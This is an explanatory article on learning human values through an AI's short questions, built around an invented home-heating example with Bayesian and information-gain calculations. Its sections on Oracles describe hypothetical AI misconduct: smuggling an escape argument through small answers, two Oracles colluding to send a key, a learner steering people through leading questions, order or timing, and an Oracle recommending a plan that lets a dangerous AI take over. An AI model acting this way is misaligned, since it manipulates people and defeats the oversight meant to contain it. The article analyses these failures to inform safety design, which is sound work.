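# Learning human values by asking short questions: how the design works and how it can be manipulated

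## The design: an AI that asks and people who answer

Learning human values by asking short questions is a design for an AI system that starts out uncertain which of several descriptions of human values is right. The system may only ask people short questions, and it uses their answers to choose among the descriptions. Nothing acts on the result until the system has chosen. The design belongs to value learning, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give a machine human goals without writing them out in full.

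Irving and Askell (2019) start from the premise that human values are too complex to write out as simple rules. By values they mean a person's whole set of detailed preferences, not general aims such as happiness or loyalty. Part of the difficulty is that values depend on facts. A rule that mentions gender, for example, works only as well as the machine can recognise gender. They cite a test of commercial gender classifiers in which systems with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. Errors like these could make a machine unfair even if its programmer had written a perfectly fair rule. Irving and Askell would rather have the machine learn values by asking people questions.

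A machine could also learn values while it works. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, compares this to how children learn theirs, and grants that it gives programmers some room to correct mistakes. But an agent learning new values already has some, and these may lead it to interfere with the learning, which he calls motivated value selection. He thinks the problem is worse when the agent learns while it works, because its current values then drive everything it does.

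Another reason for the AI to ask first and act later is that it could do damage while it is still learning. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a forum post on teaching moral concepts to machines, describes a kind of learner that guesses, sees the right answer and corrects itself. For some problems, mathematicians can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes such a learner will make. But they cannot predict when the mistakes will come, as the post points out, and one could fall on a decision that matters more than all the others.

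### The loop

The designers first give the AI, or learner, a set of value models. A value model is a candidate description of what people want, precise enough to rank outcomes or actions. "People want to be comfortable" is too vague because it doesn't settle whether people prefer a warm house at a high price to a cool house at a low one. The designers also give each value model a starting probability, based on how plausible they find it before anyone answers a question.

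The learner then picks a short question and sends it to a person, who gives a brief answer, often just yes or no. To interpret the answer, the learner also needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer is, given a question and a value model. Using Bayes' rule, the learner raises the probability of value models that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the others. It keeps asking questions until it meets a stopping rule, such as the leading model reaching 95% probability or a fixed number of questions. The learner then passes the leading model to a separate system, which acts on it.

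The stopping rule needs care because, in the formalism that Armstrong uses, an agent can remain uncertain about values even after it has collected all the morally relevant evidence. A learner that stops only when its confidence reaches a threshold might therefore never stop. A learner with a limit on questions may reach that limit with nothing settled, so its designers have to decide beforehand what happens then. It could hand over nothing, the whole set of probabilities, or the leading candidate, even if that candidate is only slightly ahead. Handing over nothing is the cautious choice, but the system may then never do any work.

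### One round, about the heating

This example and its numbers are invented. A household wants an AI to run its heating at night, and the learner has two models of what the household values. The warmth model ranks a 19-degree bedroom with a higher bill above a 15-degree bedroom with a lower one, and the thrift model ranks them the other way round. The learner starts by giving each model a 50% probability.

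The learner asks, "Would you pay a pound more a night for a warm bedroom?" Its response model gives a 90% chance of a yes from a household that fits the warmth model and a 20% chance from one that fits the thrift model. These chances aren't 100% and 0% because people sometimes misread questions or say yes to be agreeable. The household says yes. Out of a hundred households, fifty of each kind, 45 warmth households and 10 thrift households would say yes. Warmth households would therefore give 45 of the 55 yeses, so the learner raises the probability of the warmth model from 50% to 82%.

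That is below a 95% threshold, so the learner asks another question: "Would you wear a jumper in bed to save money?" The household says no. Suppose 90% of warmth households would say no to this, compared with 20% of thrift households, and the two answers are linked only by the household's values. The probability of the warmth model then rises to a little over 95%. The learner stops and passes the model to the heating controller, which has not changed anything until now.

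If this household really wants the nursery warm and every other room cold, neither value model describes its preferences. The learner would still ask its questions, pass its threshold and output a wrong model with 95% confidence, because the probabilities only compare the models on the list with each other.

### An Oracle turned round

In AI safety, an Oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is exchanging questions and answers with people. (In active learning, the same word means the person who answers the machine's queries, but here it always means the AI.) The reference entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In the usual version, people ask and the AI answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines at length how one might control such a system, including physical security, the chance that an Oracle might talk people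 into things, and which questions are safe to ask it. The paper concludes that even this narrow approach raises considerable challenges.

Like an Oracle, the learner can only send messages, and has no robot arm or bank account. But here the AI asks the questions and people answer them. Physical security stays the same, while the concern about persuasion shifts from the AI's answers to its questions, which look more innocent and are usually much shorter. (There is also a low-bandwidth Oracle, which may transmit only a small amount of information in its answers.) The most important change seems to be that the learner chooses what to ask about, whereas people choose the subject when they consult an ordinary Oracle. The learner can also base each question on all the answers so far.

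The handover is also a message, which is easy to overlook. The learner gives the acting system very little information by naming one of two value models that the designers wrote. If it could write and send its own value model, it would have a far larger channel to the outside world than any of its questions provides.

### Values as the thing to be learned

Work on value loading supplies the design's set of candidate values and the idea of weighing them by evidence. Value loading is the problem of how to cause an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and Armstrong uses the term interchangeably with value learning and value selection. The best-known treatment of the problem is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 20*, he regarded controlling what an AI can do as a short-term measure, after which people will have to select what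 it wants. The timing is difficult because an AI that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent any value that means something to humans, while one that is already superintelligent may resist having its motives changed.

Daniel Dewey, to whom the forum article "Value loading" credits its content, has a formula for an agent that acts under uncertainty about its own values. The agent picks the action a that gives the largest value of

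Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

Here e is the evidence so far, w is a possible world, u is a candidate utility function (a rule that gives each world a score), and C(u) is the claim that u is the correct one. Much as the forum post *Cake, or death!* describes it, the formula scores every world that might follow from the action under every candidate, weights each score by the chance that the candidate is correct in that world, and weights the result by the chance of that world. Dewey illustrates the last term, the chance that a candidate is correct in a given world, with an AI that trusts its programmers completely. The utility function that ranks cake above death has probability 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better, and probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite.

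The value models in the question-asking design correspond to the candidates u in the formula. People's answers enter through the term P(C(u) | w), and a response model is one way to calculate it. The design differs from the formula in the actions it allows. A value-loading agent can ask its programmers a question or take other actions, such as baking the cake, while the question-asking design allows only questions.

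Dewey also lists questions that the formula leaves open, and most of them apply to this design too. One is how to represent all possible utility functions. A short list of value models avoids this problem only by leaving nearly all of them out, as in the example of the household with the nursery. Another is whether C(u) should mean that u is true or that people believe it. A learner that relies only on people's answers is in practice committed to something like the second reading.

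Ernest Davis, whose response to Bostrom is quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, thinks that understanding ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in AI. He would name a collection of admirable dead people and tell the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specifies dead people because Bostrom would predict that the AI will manipulate living ones. One reader replied that the machine could rewrite the books about them. The question-asking design is exposed to manipulation because it consults living people, but they can answer questions about matters that the dead never had to consider.

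### Choosing what to ask

The method for choosing questions comes from active preference learning, in which a machine picks the cases it wants a human to judge. The basic recipe in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* is to find a case on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, if possible one that splits them in half, ask the user about it, and drop the hypotheses that the answer contradicts. For language models that need to find out what a particular user wants, *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) instead recommends rating a question by its expected value of information, meaning how much the answer may improve the machine's decisions. The two criteria can favour different questions. An answer about the colour of the bedroom walls might rule out half the value models but make no difference to decisions about the heating. Expected value of information often takes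 too much computation to calculate exactly, so the machine has to approximate it.

Partial versions of this design already exist. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) train language models for question-answering conversations of a fixed length, in which the model either reasons about possible answers or asks the user to clarify. The fixed length serves as a stopping rule. However, the model that asks the questions is also the one that uses what it learns from the user.

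Assistance games go further in mixing learning with action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting in a shared environment, and only the human knows the goal. The robot keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it after every human move, before making its own. In an example with two goals, they take turns placing blocks. The robot therefore starts building before it is sure what to build, which may well be sensible with blocks. A learner that only asks questions would not move any blocks until the handover.

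There seems to be no founding paper for the whole design. Its name describes a combination of ideas from work on Oracles, value loading and active preference learning, and from Vanessa Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, a proposal in which an AI asks its user formal questions and explains them in ordinary language. The closest thing to an early statement is a footnote in which Armstrong imagines a simple agent that learns its values by asking questions and receiving answers. A 2016 forum post, *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, describes an AI that updates its values from human answers and must decide whether to ask one of a hundred Harrys, who will all say cake, or the one Gertrude, who will say death. Both texts bring up the arrangement to show how an agent could abuse it, and neither recommends it.

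### What has to be true for it to work

The design assumes that short questions have little influence on the people who read them, that the answers give information about what those people value, and that the AI has no reason to steer them.

The main reason to expect short questions to have little influence is that they contain so little, but they do reveal something about the asker. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports online studies in which 50 participants correctly identified, from a robot's questions alone, what it had and had not learned. Users found the questions random and misleading when the robot chose them only for what it could learn from them. The studies do not show that anyone's values changed, but a person who has guessed what the machine is unsure about may well answer with that in mind. Wording could matter too. "Would you let the bedroom go cold to save a pound?" gives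 the household the same choice as the learner's first question but might lead to a different decision.

Answers can only reveal values that are already somewhat settled. A family in its first week in a new house, for example, can say yes to a warm bedroom without having a firm view on it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, note that most work on learning preferences assumes people choose more or less optimally according to preferences they already have, and that such methods can fail when people are still finding out what they want. They study a human who learns the unknown payoffs of several levers by pulling them, while a robot that tries to help sees which levers the human pulls but not the payoffs. People who did better on their own did not necessarily do better with the robot's help. A human could gain more by choosing in a way that let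 the robot infer the payoffs. This suggests that even a sensible person may be a poor source of answers to an AI's questions if the response model misjudges how that person arrives at them.

Limiting the learner to questions removes most of its means of doing harm, but it does not change the learner's goals. If the learner still chooses by the value-loading formula, the worlds it scores include everything the acting system will do after the handover, so its score depends on which value model wins. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a 2014 forum post, warns that an AI too weak for cruder methods could use leading questions to arrive at the morality it prefers. It could do this without lying. For instance, a learner scored on low heating bills would do better if the thrift model won, and it could make that more likely by asking about warm bedrooms in July.

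## How much influence a short question can carry

The learner can affect the household in three ways. Its questions may change what people think, people's answers shift the probabilities of the value models, and the heating controller later acts on whichever model is selected. Designers can limit the bandwidth of the questions and answers, meaning the number of bits each message can carry. With k bits, a sender can choose among 2^k messages, so a yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight questions carries three. This does not limit the controller's actions, because the learner needs only one bit to name the warmth model, and the controller may then run the boiler all winter.

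Paul Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, describes how a system can go wrong when it acts on the answers to innocuous-looking questions. A group of people directing an AI first ask what the user wants and get back a description of the user's values. They then ask which behaviour is best according to that description. Christiano thinks the resulting system no longer cooperates with its user. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the reason: the system optimises for an approximate model of the user's values, which may be wrong. The question-asking design takes the same two steps, however short its questions are.

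### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The most careful argument for small messages is about an AI that answers questions. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, a paper he wrote with Xavier O'Rorke, assumes the worst about such an Oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to get out of its box, and it can find an argument that would convince its user, Alice, to release it. The box itself is perfect, so the Oracle has to put the argument into its answer. A longer argument is more likely to work, but persuasion is hard to model, so Armstrong replaces the argument with a secret key, K. An eavesdropper called Eve sees everything that Alice sees, and if Eve learns the key, the Oracle gets the greatest possible reward. (Eve can stand for Alice herself after she has heard the argument.)

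Alice protects herself by giving the Oracle a list L of allowed answers, with far fewer entries than there are possible keys. She defines her question mainly through the reward. If she wants to know which company's shares will do best this year, she lists the companies, waits until the end of the year and pays the Oracle

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here o is the company the Oracle named, r(o) is that company's rank, and |L| is the number of companies on the list. With five companies, the Oracle gets 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. Alice can also ask about things that are harder to measure. For example, to choose among a thousand research projects, she can fund the Oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the Oracle if she thinks its choice did better.

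This should be safe because the key does not fit into one answer. The Oracle also gains nothing by sending part of the key and leaving the rest for later, because its reward is episodic, meaning that it depends on a single answer and Alice settles it before the next one. The Oracle's best option is therefore to name the company it expects to do well. (The paper's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.)

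The argument depends on Alice choosing a short enough list, although she doesn't know how long the key is. Armstrong admits that the smallest dangerous message could be tiny if someone has built the box badly, or huge if the Oracle has to convince a large group of sceptics who each have a veto. The argument also depends on the reward being episodic. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the work, one reader asked whether Armstrong was assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that people give the Oracle its reward, so they can in theory make it episodic and train the Oracle that way. This leaves open whether the training would produce an Oracle that optimises only for the current episode.

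Several small answers can add up to a dangerous one. In Armstrong's example, the key is six bits long and Alice has to find the one safe door among a hundred. She asks one Oracle for the first digit of the door's number and another for the second. Each digit has ten possible values, enough to carry three bits, so the two Oracles can send the whole key. They can do this without communicating, because the second Oracle would finish the key if it suspected that only a few bits were missing, and the first can anticipate this and send its half. Alice can't prevent this by rewarding the first Oracle early, because she can't check either digit until she has both. She would be safe if the doors came in two stages, with a sign behind the correct first door, because she could then reward the first Oracle before consulting the second. Armstrong concludes that the best questions for this design break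 down into small parts, each of which Alice can check before asking about the next.

### When the AI asks the questions

The counterpart here to the list of allowed answers is a question menu, a fixed list of questions that the learner may ask. Checking the answers is much harder to carry over. In 2019 Armstrong ran a competition for good questions to ask Oracles and reminded entrants that every question needed an automated way of checking the answer. Alice's question about companies can be checked against share prices. The learner is needed because there is no record of the household's true values, so there is nothing to check answers against.

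Without a check after each question, the whole interview becomes one long episode. If the learner's objective favors one value model, it can use each question to move the result part of the way toward that model, like the two Oracles with the doors. Designers could score each question as soon as the household answers it, for example by how much the answer reduces the learner's uncertainty. This would restore short episodes, but the score would come from the learner's own response model, with no outside check to reveal errors in that model.

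The reversal may also make it harder for the learner to persuade the household. A persuader does better when it knows its audience, and a learner that receives only yes or no finds out little about the household from each answer. This helps less if the learner already knows a lot about people in general.

### Counting the bits

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. The free text uses 27 symbols, the letters of the English alphabet and a space.

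| What the learner may choose | Possible choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One question from a menu of 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| Twenty questions from that menu, one after another | 10^60 | about 200 |
| A question of 100 free characters | about 10^143 | about 475 |
| The order of twenty fixed questions | about 2.4 × 10^18 | about 61 |
| The second within an hour at which to ask one question | 3,600 | about 12 |

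The figure for free text is too high for any real question, since most strings of 100 letters are gibberish. Typical English carries a little under three bits a word, by Saunders's conversion. Free text still gives the learner far more choice than the menu does.

The menu's main advantage is that people can read all of it beforehand, whereas nobody could read every possible question of 100 characters. At 30 seconds a question, one person could review a thousand questions in a little over eight hours and cross out any that were frightening or suggested their own answer.

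Somebody needs to read the menu, because the bit count depends only on how many messages the learner could choose from and doesn't limit the effect of any one of them. A fire alarm carries one bit and can empty a building. Suppose the heating menu included the question "Did you know that your landlord is selling the house?" The learner would need ten bits to choose it, the same as for a question about jumpers.

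Armstrong's toy experiment has 26 imaginary companies, A to Z, whose average profits fall by one at each step, from 23 for A to −2 for Z. The Oracle names one company from a random list of 14, which takes less than four bits. In one version, naming a company changes its average profit by 10. The profit rises for A, C, E and every second company after them, and falls for the others. Naming company I raises its average profit from 15 to 25, which is more than the 23 that A makes when it is not named. Armstrong therefore recommends questions whose best answer stays the best after people have heard it. In *Predicting perverse donors* he warns more generally that an AI that can only make predictions can still act through people's reactions to them.

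A choice can also do harm when every option is acceptable. Armstrong's forum post *Contest* (2019), which announced the competition, says that a low-bandwidth Oracle has limited potential for manipulation because it can choose from only a few answers. One commenter imagined people asking such an Oracle to choose among several plans when a dangerous AI is about to appear. One of the plans would stop the AI. The Oracle would recommend a different one, because the AI would otherwise take over and give the Oracle its maximum reward. People might have written and approved every plan without noticing anything wrong.

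Checking a question menu by reading it has a similar weakness. "Does anyone sleep in the back bedroom?" could upset a couple whose son moved out last week after a quarrel, even though it looks harmless on the menu. The people who approve the menu have to judge it for households in general, so they can miss how a question will affect a particular household on the evening the learner asks it.

### Order, timing and follow-up questions

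Even with an approved menu, the learner can influence people through the order and timing of its questions. If the designers chose the twenty questions and let the learner decide only their order, that order could carry about 61 bits. Choosing the exact second to send a question gives the learner slightly more freedom than choosing which question to send. A program that reads the log could decode a message from those seconds, though no household would. Timing can also affect people without a hidden message, as when the learner asks about warm bedrooms in July. Designers can close the timing channel by sending questions at fixed times.

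Follow-up questions are harder to deal with because, after five answers, the learner has some information about the household and can pick the question most likely to sway it. This doesn't raise the bit count, since twenty choices from the menu carry about 200 bits whether or not the learner takes earlier answers into account. A follow-up can also reveal what the learner expected. If the household says yes to a higher bill and the learner immediately asks about the bill again, the household may conclude that yes was the wrong answer.

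Reading every possible sequence of questions soon becomes impractical. A menu of a thousand questions has almost a million ordered pairs. At 30 seconds a pair, one person working 40 hours a week would need about four years to read them all. Sequences of three would take about four thousand years. Designers could instead shuffle the questions at random, which would remove the signal in their order but prevent the learner from following up on a surprising answer.

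### What brevity costs

Short answers limit how many value models the learner can tell apart. If two models predict the same answer to every question, the interview cannot separate them. A series of n answers with k options each can turn out in k^n ways, so it can separate at most k^n models. For example, ten yes-or-no answers can separate at most 1,024 models.

Ten yes-or-no answers are just enough for an invented house with ten rooms, each of which the household wants either warm or cool. If its wishes for each room can also differ between morning, afternoon, evening and night, there are 40 settings and about 1.1 trillion possible models, so the learner needs at least 40 yes-or-no answers. Offering more options per question helps, since ten answers with five options each could separate up to about 9.8 million models. These are upper limits, and the learner will need more answers when people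 make mistakes.

Short questions also leave out consequences that people would want to know about. Suppose that a cold bedroom in this house leads to mould. "Would you pay a pound more a night for a warm bedroom?" does not mention the mould, and a household that says no might have said yes if it had known. The learner may know much more than the household about such things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, criticises earlier theoretical work on whether an AI will let people switch it off for assuming that humans know everything the AI knows. It points out that an AI might have vast amounts of private information. *Contest* mentions a related drawback of the safer Oracle designs, which is that people cannot have long discussions with the Oracle to clarify terms. A household that can only say yes or no cannot ask whether "warm" means 17 degrees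 or 21.

Kosoy draws the opposite conclusion about length. In her Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the formal questions are about the AI's model of the world, which includes the user's values and the ways something might manipulate the user. She argues that questions about important features of the world have to be very complex, and that users could not understand them without help. The AI therefore has to explain each question and convince the user that the explanation matches the formal version. This gives the AI much more room to persuade the user than a short question would. To keep the questions safe, Kosoy relies on quantilization, which means picking at random from the best-scoring options instead of taking the best one. She does consider limiting the amount of data when the user asks the AI about possible futures, because a detailed description of a future could itself corrupt the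 user.

Some of this disagreement goes away because bandwidth measures the learner's choice, not the length of the text. The designers could attach a page of background to every question on the menu, covering the mould, the bill and the nursery, and the learner would still need only ten bits to choose one. Somebody would have to write and check a thousand pages, and might slant them unintentionally. That seems manageable for heating. Adding background would not help much with Kosoy's questions, because they are about a model that the AI builds for itself, so nobody could write the background in advance.

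### Small messages to protect the person who judges

Christiano also proposes small messages, but mainly to protect the people who supervise an AI. He works on iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. It builds a training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. The people who work on the subproblems could be attacked, and Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. A clever argument might be enough. Adding more people like them does not help, because an argument that works on one may work on all of them. He hopes instead to break each large question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He calls the problem of making a group harder to attack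 than any of its members "security amplification."

To estimate how simple the pieces must be, Christiano imagines people inventing questions and looking for attacks among them. He estimates that ten people, each writing one question every 30 seconds, could produce about two million a year. He suspects that if they searched with some skill, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. He therefore thinks it is easy to test whether a hundred million random questions (about 27 bits) include an attack, and he would feel "pretty safe" with that number. He would feel "pretty unsafe" with 10^30 questions (about 100 bits), and he is not sure where in between the danger begins. These guesses assume that the target is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knows about every problem anyone has thought of. Most households would probably be easier to attack.

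Saunders calls a person who sees only such small pieces a low-bandwidth overseer, while a high-bandwidth overseer might have between 15 minutes and a day to study whatever seems relevant. He translates Christiano's range into roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English. The learner's first question about the bedroom has twelve words, just above the lower end. A single choice from the menu of a thousand is far below the range, but ten choices in a row can produce 10^30 different interviews, which is the number that worried Christiano. Christiano's method would give each question to a different person who had not seen the others. That could work for a learner studying the values of a whole population, but a learner studying one household has only a few people to ask.

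Saunders also points out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, because one could record the person's response to every possible input. A household with a fixed menu could likewise answer all thousand questions on paper in a little over eight hours, leaving the learner nothing to ask. If the household later gave different answers in an interview, the order or timing of the questions might have influenced them, or the household might have changed its mind.

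The main objection is that people lose the context they need to judge well when they see only small pieces of a task. Wei Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that people have knowledge they can't put into words or fully use unless they see a task as a whole. This may include their understanding of what another person wants. He thinks an overseer without that knowledge would probably not be good enough. Christiano accepts that translation will get worse if no translator ever sees a whole French sentence, and that after enough rounds of splitting, the system may contain no knowledge of French and have to rely on a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the system learns to make good use of outside sources, including human experts. Saunders is less comfortable with it. He thinks such an AI no longer learns from humans how to reason, because they first have to work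 that out explicitly.

Christiano has some evidence that small pieces can be enough for a task people normally do at a glance. Saunders quotes his account of three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. They support each claim with simpler ones, such as a claim about the angle between two lines at the edge of a cat's ear, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily. But three rounds is little evidence, and a question about values may have nothing like a pixel that settles it. If the learner asks about ten rooms one at a time, a household might agree to pay a pound more a night for each, but it might well say no if asked about the total of £300 a month.

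## From answers to a choice among value models

In a made-up example, a household has a bedroom, a nursery and a hall, and wants each one either warm or cool at night. There are eight possible combinations, and the learner has a value model for each. Nothing favors one model over the others, so the learner gives each a probability of 12.5%.

### Updating on an answer

In symbols, the learner's update by Bayes' rule is:

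P(V | a, q) ∝ P(a | q, V) × P(V)

Here V is a value model, q is the question and a is the answer. P(V) is the probability of V before the answer arrives, and P(a | q, V) comes from the response model. The sign ∝ means the learner multiplies these two probabilities for every value model and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

If the household never made mistakes, three questions would be enough to identify one of the eight models, while two could separate only four. Four of the models predict a yes to "Do you want the bedroom warm?" and the other four predict a no, so either answer rules out half the list. A question about the nursery then leaves two models, and a question about the hall leaves one.

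Now suppose the household gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. A yes about the bedroom no longer rules out any model. The learner multiplies 0.125 by 0.9 for each of the four models with a warm bedroom, which gives 0.1125, and by 0.1 for each of the others, which gives 0.0125. The eight results add up to 0.5, so the learner doubles them to 0.225 and 0.025 to make them add up to 1. After one answer about each room, the model that matches all three answers has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. A learner that assumed every answer was correct would stop after these three and choose the wrong model more than a quarter of the time.

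### Choosing the next question

The learner can rank questions by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about which value model is right. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ P(V) log₂ P(V), which is 3 bits for eight equally likely models and zero when one model is certain. Either answer to the bedroom question, yes or no, would lower the entropy from 3 bits to 2.47, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces this way of choosing questions to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

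A second way of writing the gain shows more clearly what makes a question good. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use it to choose questions for a language model to ask:

Gain(q) = H(a | q) − Σ_V P(V) × H(a | q, V)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the right model. For the invented household, the formula gives these figures in bits:

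| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty for someone who knew the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want the bedroom warm? | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Do you want all three rooms warm? | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Do you want the pipes to freeze? | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Would you prefer 17.9 or 18.1 degrees? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Only one of the eight models predicts a yes about all three rooms, so the learner can guess the answer beforehand and learns less from hearing it. Every model predicts a no about the pipes, so the learner gains nothing by asking. The learner can't predict the answer to the last question, but the household doesn't know it either, so the learner would gain little from hearing it. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing a famous person. They assign a gain of 0.80 bits to "Is this person European?" but only 0.01 bits to asking whether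 the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, although both answers are hard to predict.

The best question changes as answers come in. After a yes about the bedroom, asking about the bedroom again would gain 0.21 bits, while asking about the nursery would gain 0.53. Once the household has answered for every room, the best remaining question is a summary, such as "So you want the bedroom and the nursery warm and the hall cool?" It gains 0.43 bits, twice as much as repeating any single question. A yes would raise the leading model's probability from 73% to 96%, past a 95% threshold after four questions. However, people are also most likely to say yes to this question out of politeness, which the response model doesn't account for.

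### Differences that make no difference

Suppose now that the hall has no radiator. The learner would still gain 0.53 bits by asking about it, but the question's expected value of information would be zero. The formula for that value is:

VOI(q) = Σ_a P(a | q) × max_x Σ_V P(V | a, q) U_V(x) − max_x Σ_V P(V) U_V(x)

Here x is an action and U_V(x) is the score that model V gives it. The formula takes the score of the best action after each possible answer, averages these scores over the answers, and subtracts the score of the best action the learner could choose without asking. If two models recommend the same action, the learner gains nothing by telling them apart.

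A question's value also depends on the stakes. Suppose a wrong setting does £10 of harm a night in the nursery and £1 in the bedroom. Before any question, the learner has a 50% chance of getting the nursery wrong, so the expected loss is £5. One answer cuts the chance to 10% and the expected loss to £1, so the question is worth £4. The same question about the bedroom is worth 40p, although each question yields 0.53 bits of information.

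A learner that values one question at a time can stop too early. After a single yes about the nursery, the learner will heat it. If it asks again and gets a no, the two answers cancel out and it has no reason to stop heating, so a second question is worth nothing by itself. Two more questions together are worth 72p, because two noes would change the decision. Scoring questions by information gain avoids this problem, since the second question still scores 0.21 bits.

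A learner could often ignore many of the differences between value models. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that infinitely many reward functions (rules that score outcomes) can lead to the same best behaviour. A robot whose reward function differs from a person's may therefore still act exactly as that person would wish.

But the behaviour has to be the same in every situation the system will meet, and designers may not know what those are. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an agent to book flights. She wants them cheap, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the agent's reward function until it picks the right flight from the day's list, a $7 nonstop. She has forgotten to mention overnight flights, and doesn't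 notice because the agent never picked one. Later, given a different list, it books one. A question about overnight flights would have had no value for the first day's decision. The household would be in the same position if somebody put a radiator in the hall.

Some recent systems choose or evaluate questions by how useful they are for a specific task. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring someone's values from a few survey answers, picks questions for what they reveal about the other answers it has to predict, rather than about the person's values in general. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) tests a question-asking system on simulated investors and measures regret, which is how much worse the system's recommendation is than the best one for that investor. The system had lower regret than the rival methods within the first few questions.

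Questions also take up people's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models the trade-off between the burden of asking and a better-fitting response, for a language model that knows how preferences vary among users but not what this user prefers. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give a stopping rule for robots: subtract the cost of each question from its information gain, and stop when even the best question comes out negative. They prove that this rule maximises total gain minus cost, but that may not be optimal for the person who lives with the result. If each question cost the equivalent of 0.45 bits, the learner would ask about the three rooms, skip the summary and stop at 73%. A household's time is also hard to value in bits, and easier to value in pounds. At 50p a question, it is worth asking about the nursery but not the bedroom.

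### Wrong answers and the number of questions

With 10% random error, a yes-or-no question can gain at most 0.53 bits on average. The learner starts three bits short of certainty, so identifying the right model takes at least 3 ÷ 0.53, or about 5.7, questions on average. Some doubt remains however many questions it asks, though it may pass a 95% threshold sooner if the answers happen to agree, as they did with the summary question. By the same calculation, the minimum for a ten-room house is about 19 questions instead of ten, and for a house with 40 separate settings it is about 75.

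Computer scientists call this problem binary search with noisy answers. In ordinary binary search, a person looking up a word in a dictionary opens it in the middle and discards the half that can't contain the word. One wrong answer ruins the search because the word is in the discarded half. The noisy version keeps every candidate and splits the probability in half instead of the list. The learner does this when it chooses questions by information gain. Because it discards no candidates, a value model whose probability has dropped to 2.5% can still recover.

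A related puzzle, the Rényi–Ulam game, replaces random errors with lies. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam posed it independently. In Ulam's version, one player thinks of a number up to a million and the other must find it by asking yes-or-no questions, but the first player may lie once. Twenty questions are enough without lies, and 25 are enough when one lie is allowed.

For the eight value models, the game takes six questions. With n questions and at most one lie, each model could produce n + 1 different series of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Five questions allow 32 series, too few for the 48 that eight models need. Six allow 64, and the models need only 56. The learner can ask whether each of the three rooms should be warm, then ask of each pair of rooms whether they should have the same setting. Any single false answer will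 then contradict the others in a way that identifies it. The learner can set all six questions in advance.

This guarantee ends at one wrong answer. With 10% random error, six answers contain no more than one mistake about 89% of the time.

People's mistakes may be systematic. If the household takes "warm" to mean 21 degrees and the learner takes it to mean 19, the household will give the same misleading answer every time the learner asks, and the update would count each repetition as new evidence. Wording can also cause such errors.

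The error rate is another assumption. If the learner assumes 10% and asks about each room until the yeses and noes differ by two, its confidence in the leading model will be about 96%. But if people are actually wrong 30% of the time, that model will be right in only 60% of households. Mindermann and colleagues found that their assumption about human accuracy might need tuning for each use, because the learner asks more questions than necessary when the value is too low and can become overconfident when it is too high.

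### Language models that ask about preferences

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of this procedure. The system first learns from complete profiles how preferences correlate across a population. It then asks a new user five questions, updating by Bayes' rule after each answer and choosing the next question either by information gain or by which preference it can predict least well. The preferences concern how an AI should explain its answers to problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, for example with humour or with formal definitions. On average, each user cares about only two to four of these features.

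A language model scored the explanations on a scale where 0 meant an explanation written without knowing anything about the user and 100 meant one written with the user's full list of preferences. The system scored between 77 and 87, depending on the subject. A language model that had learned by trial and error to ask questions scored between 55 and 76. That model asked everybody the same questions on the mathematics problems.

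A method that used no questions and gave everyone the average user's preferences scored between 72 and 82, so the five questions added only four to six points. Choosing the questions carefully instead of at random saved about one question per user. Most of the system's success seems to come from general information about people. The users were simulated, without the inconsistent or changing preferences of real people.

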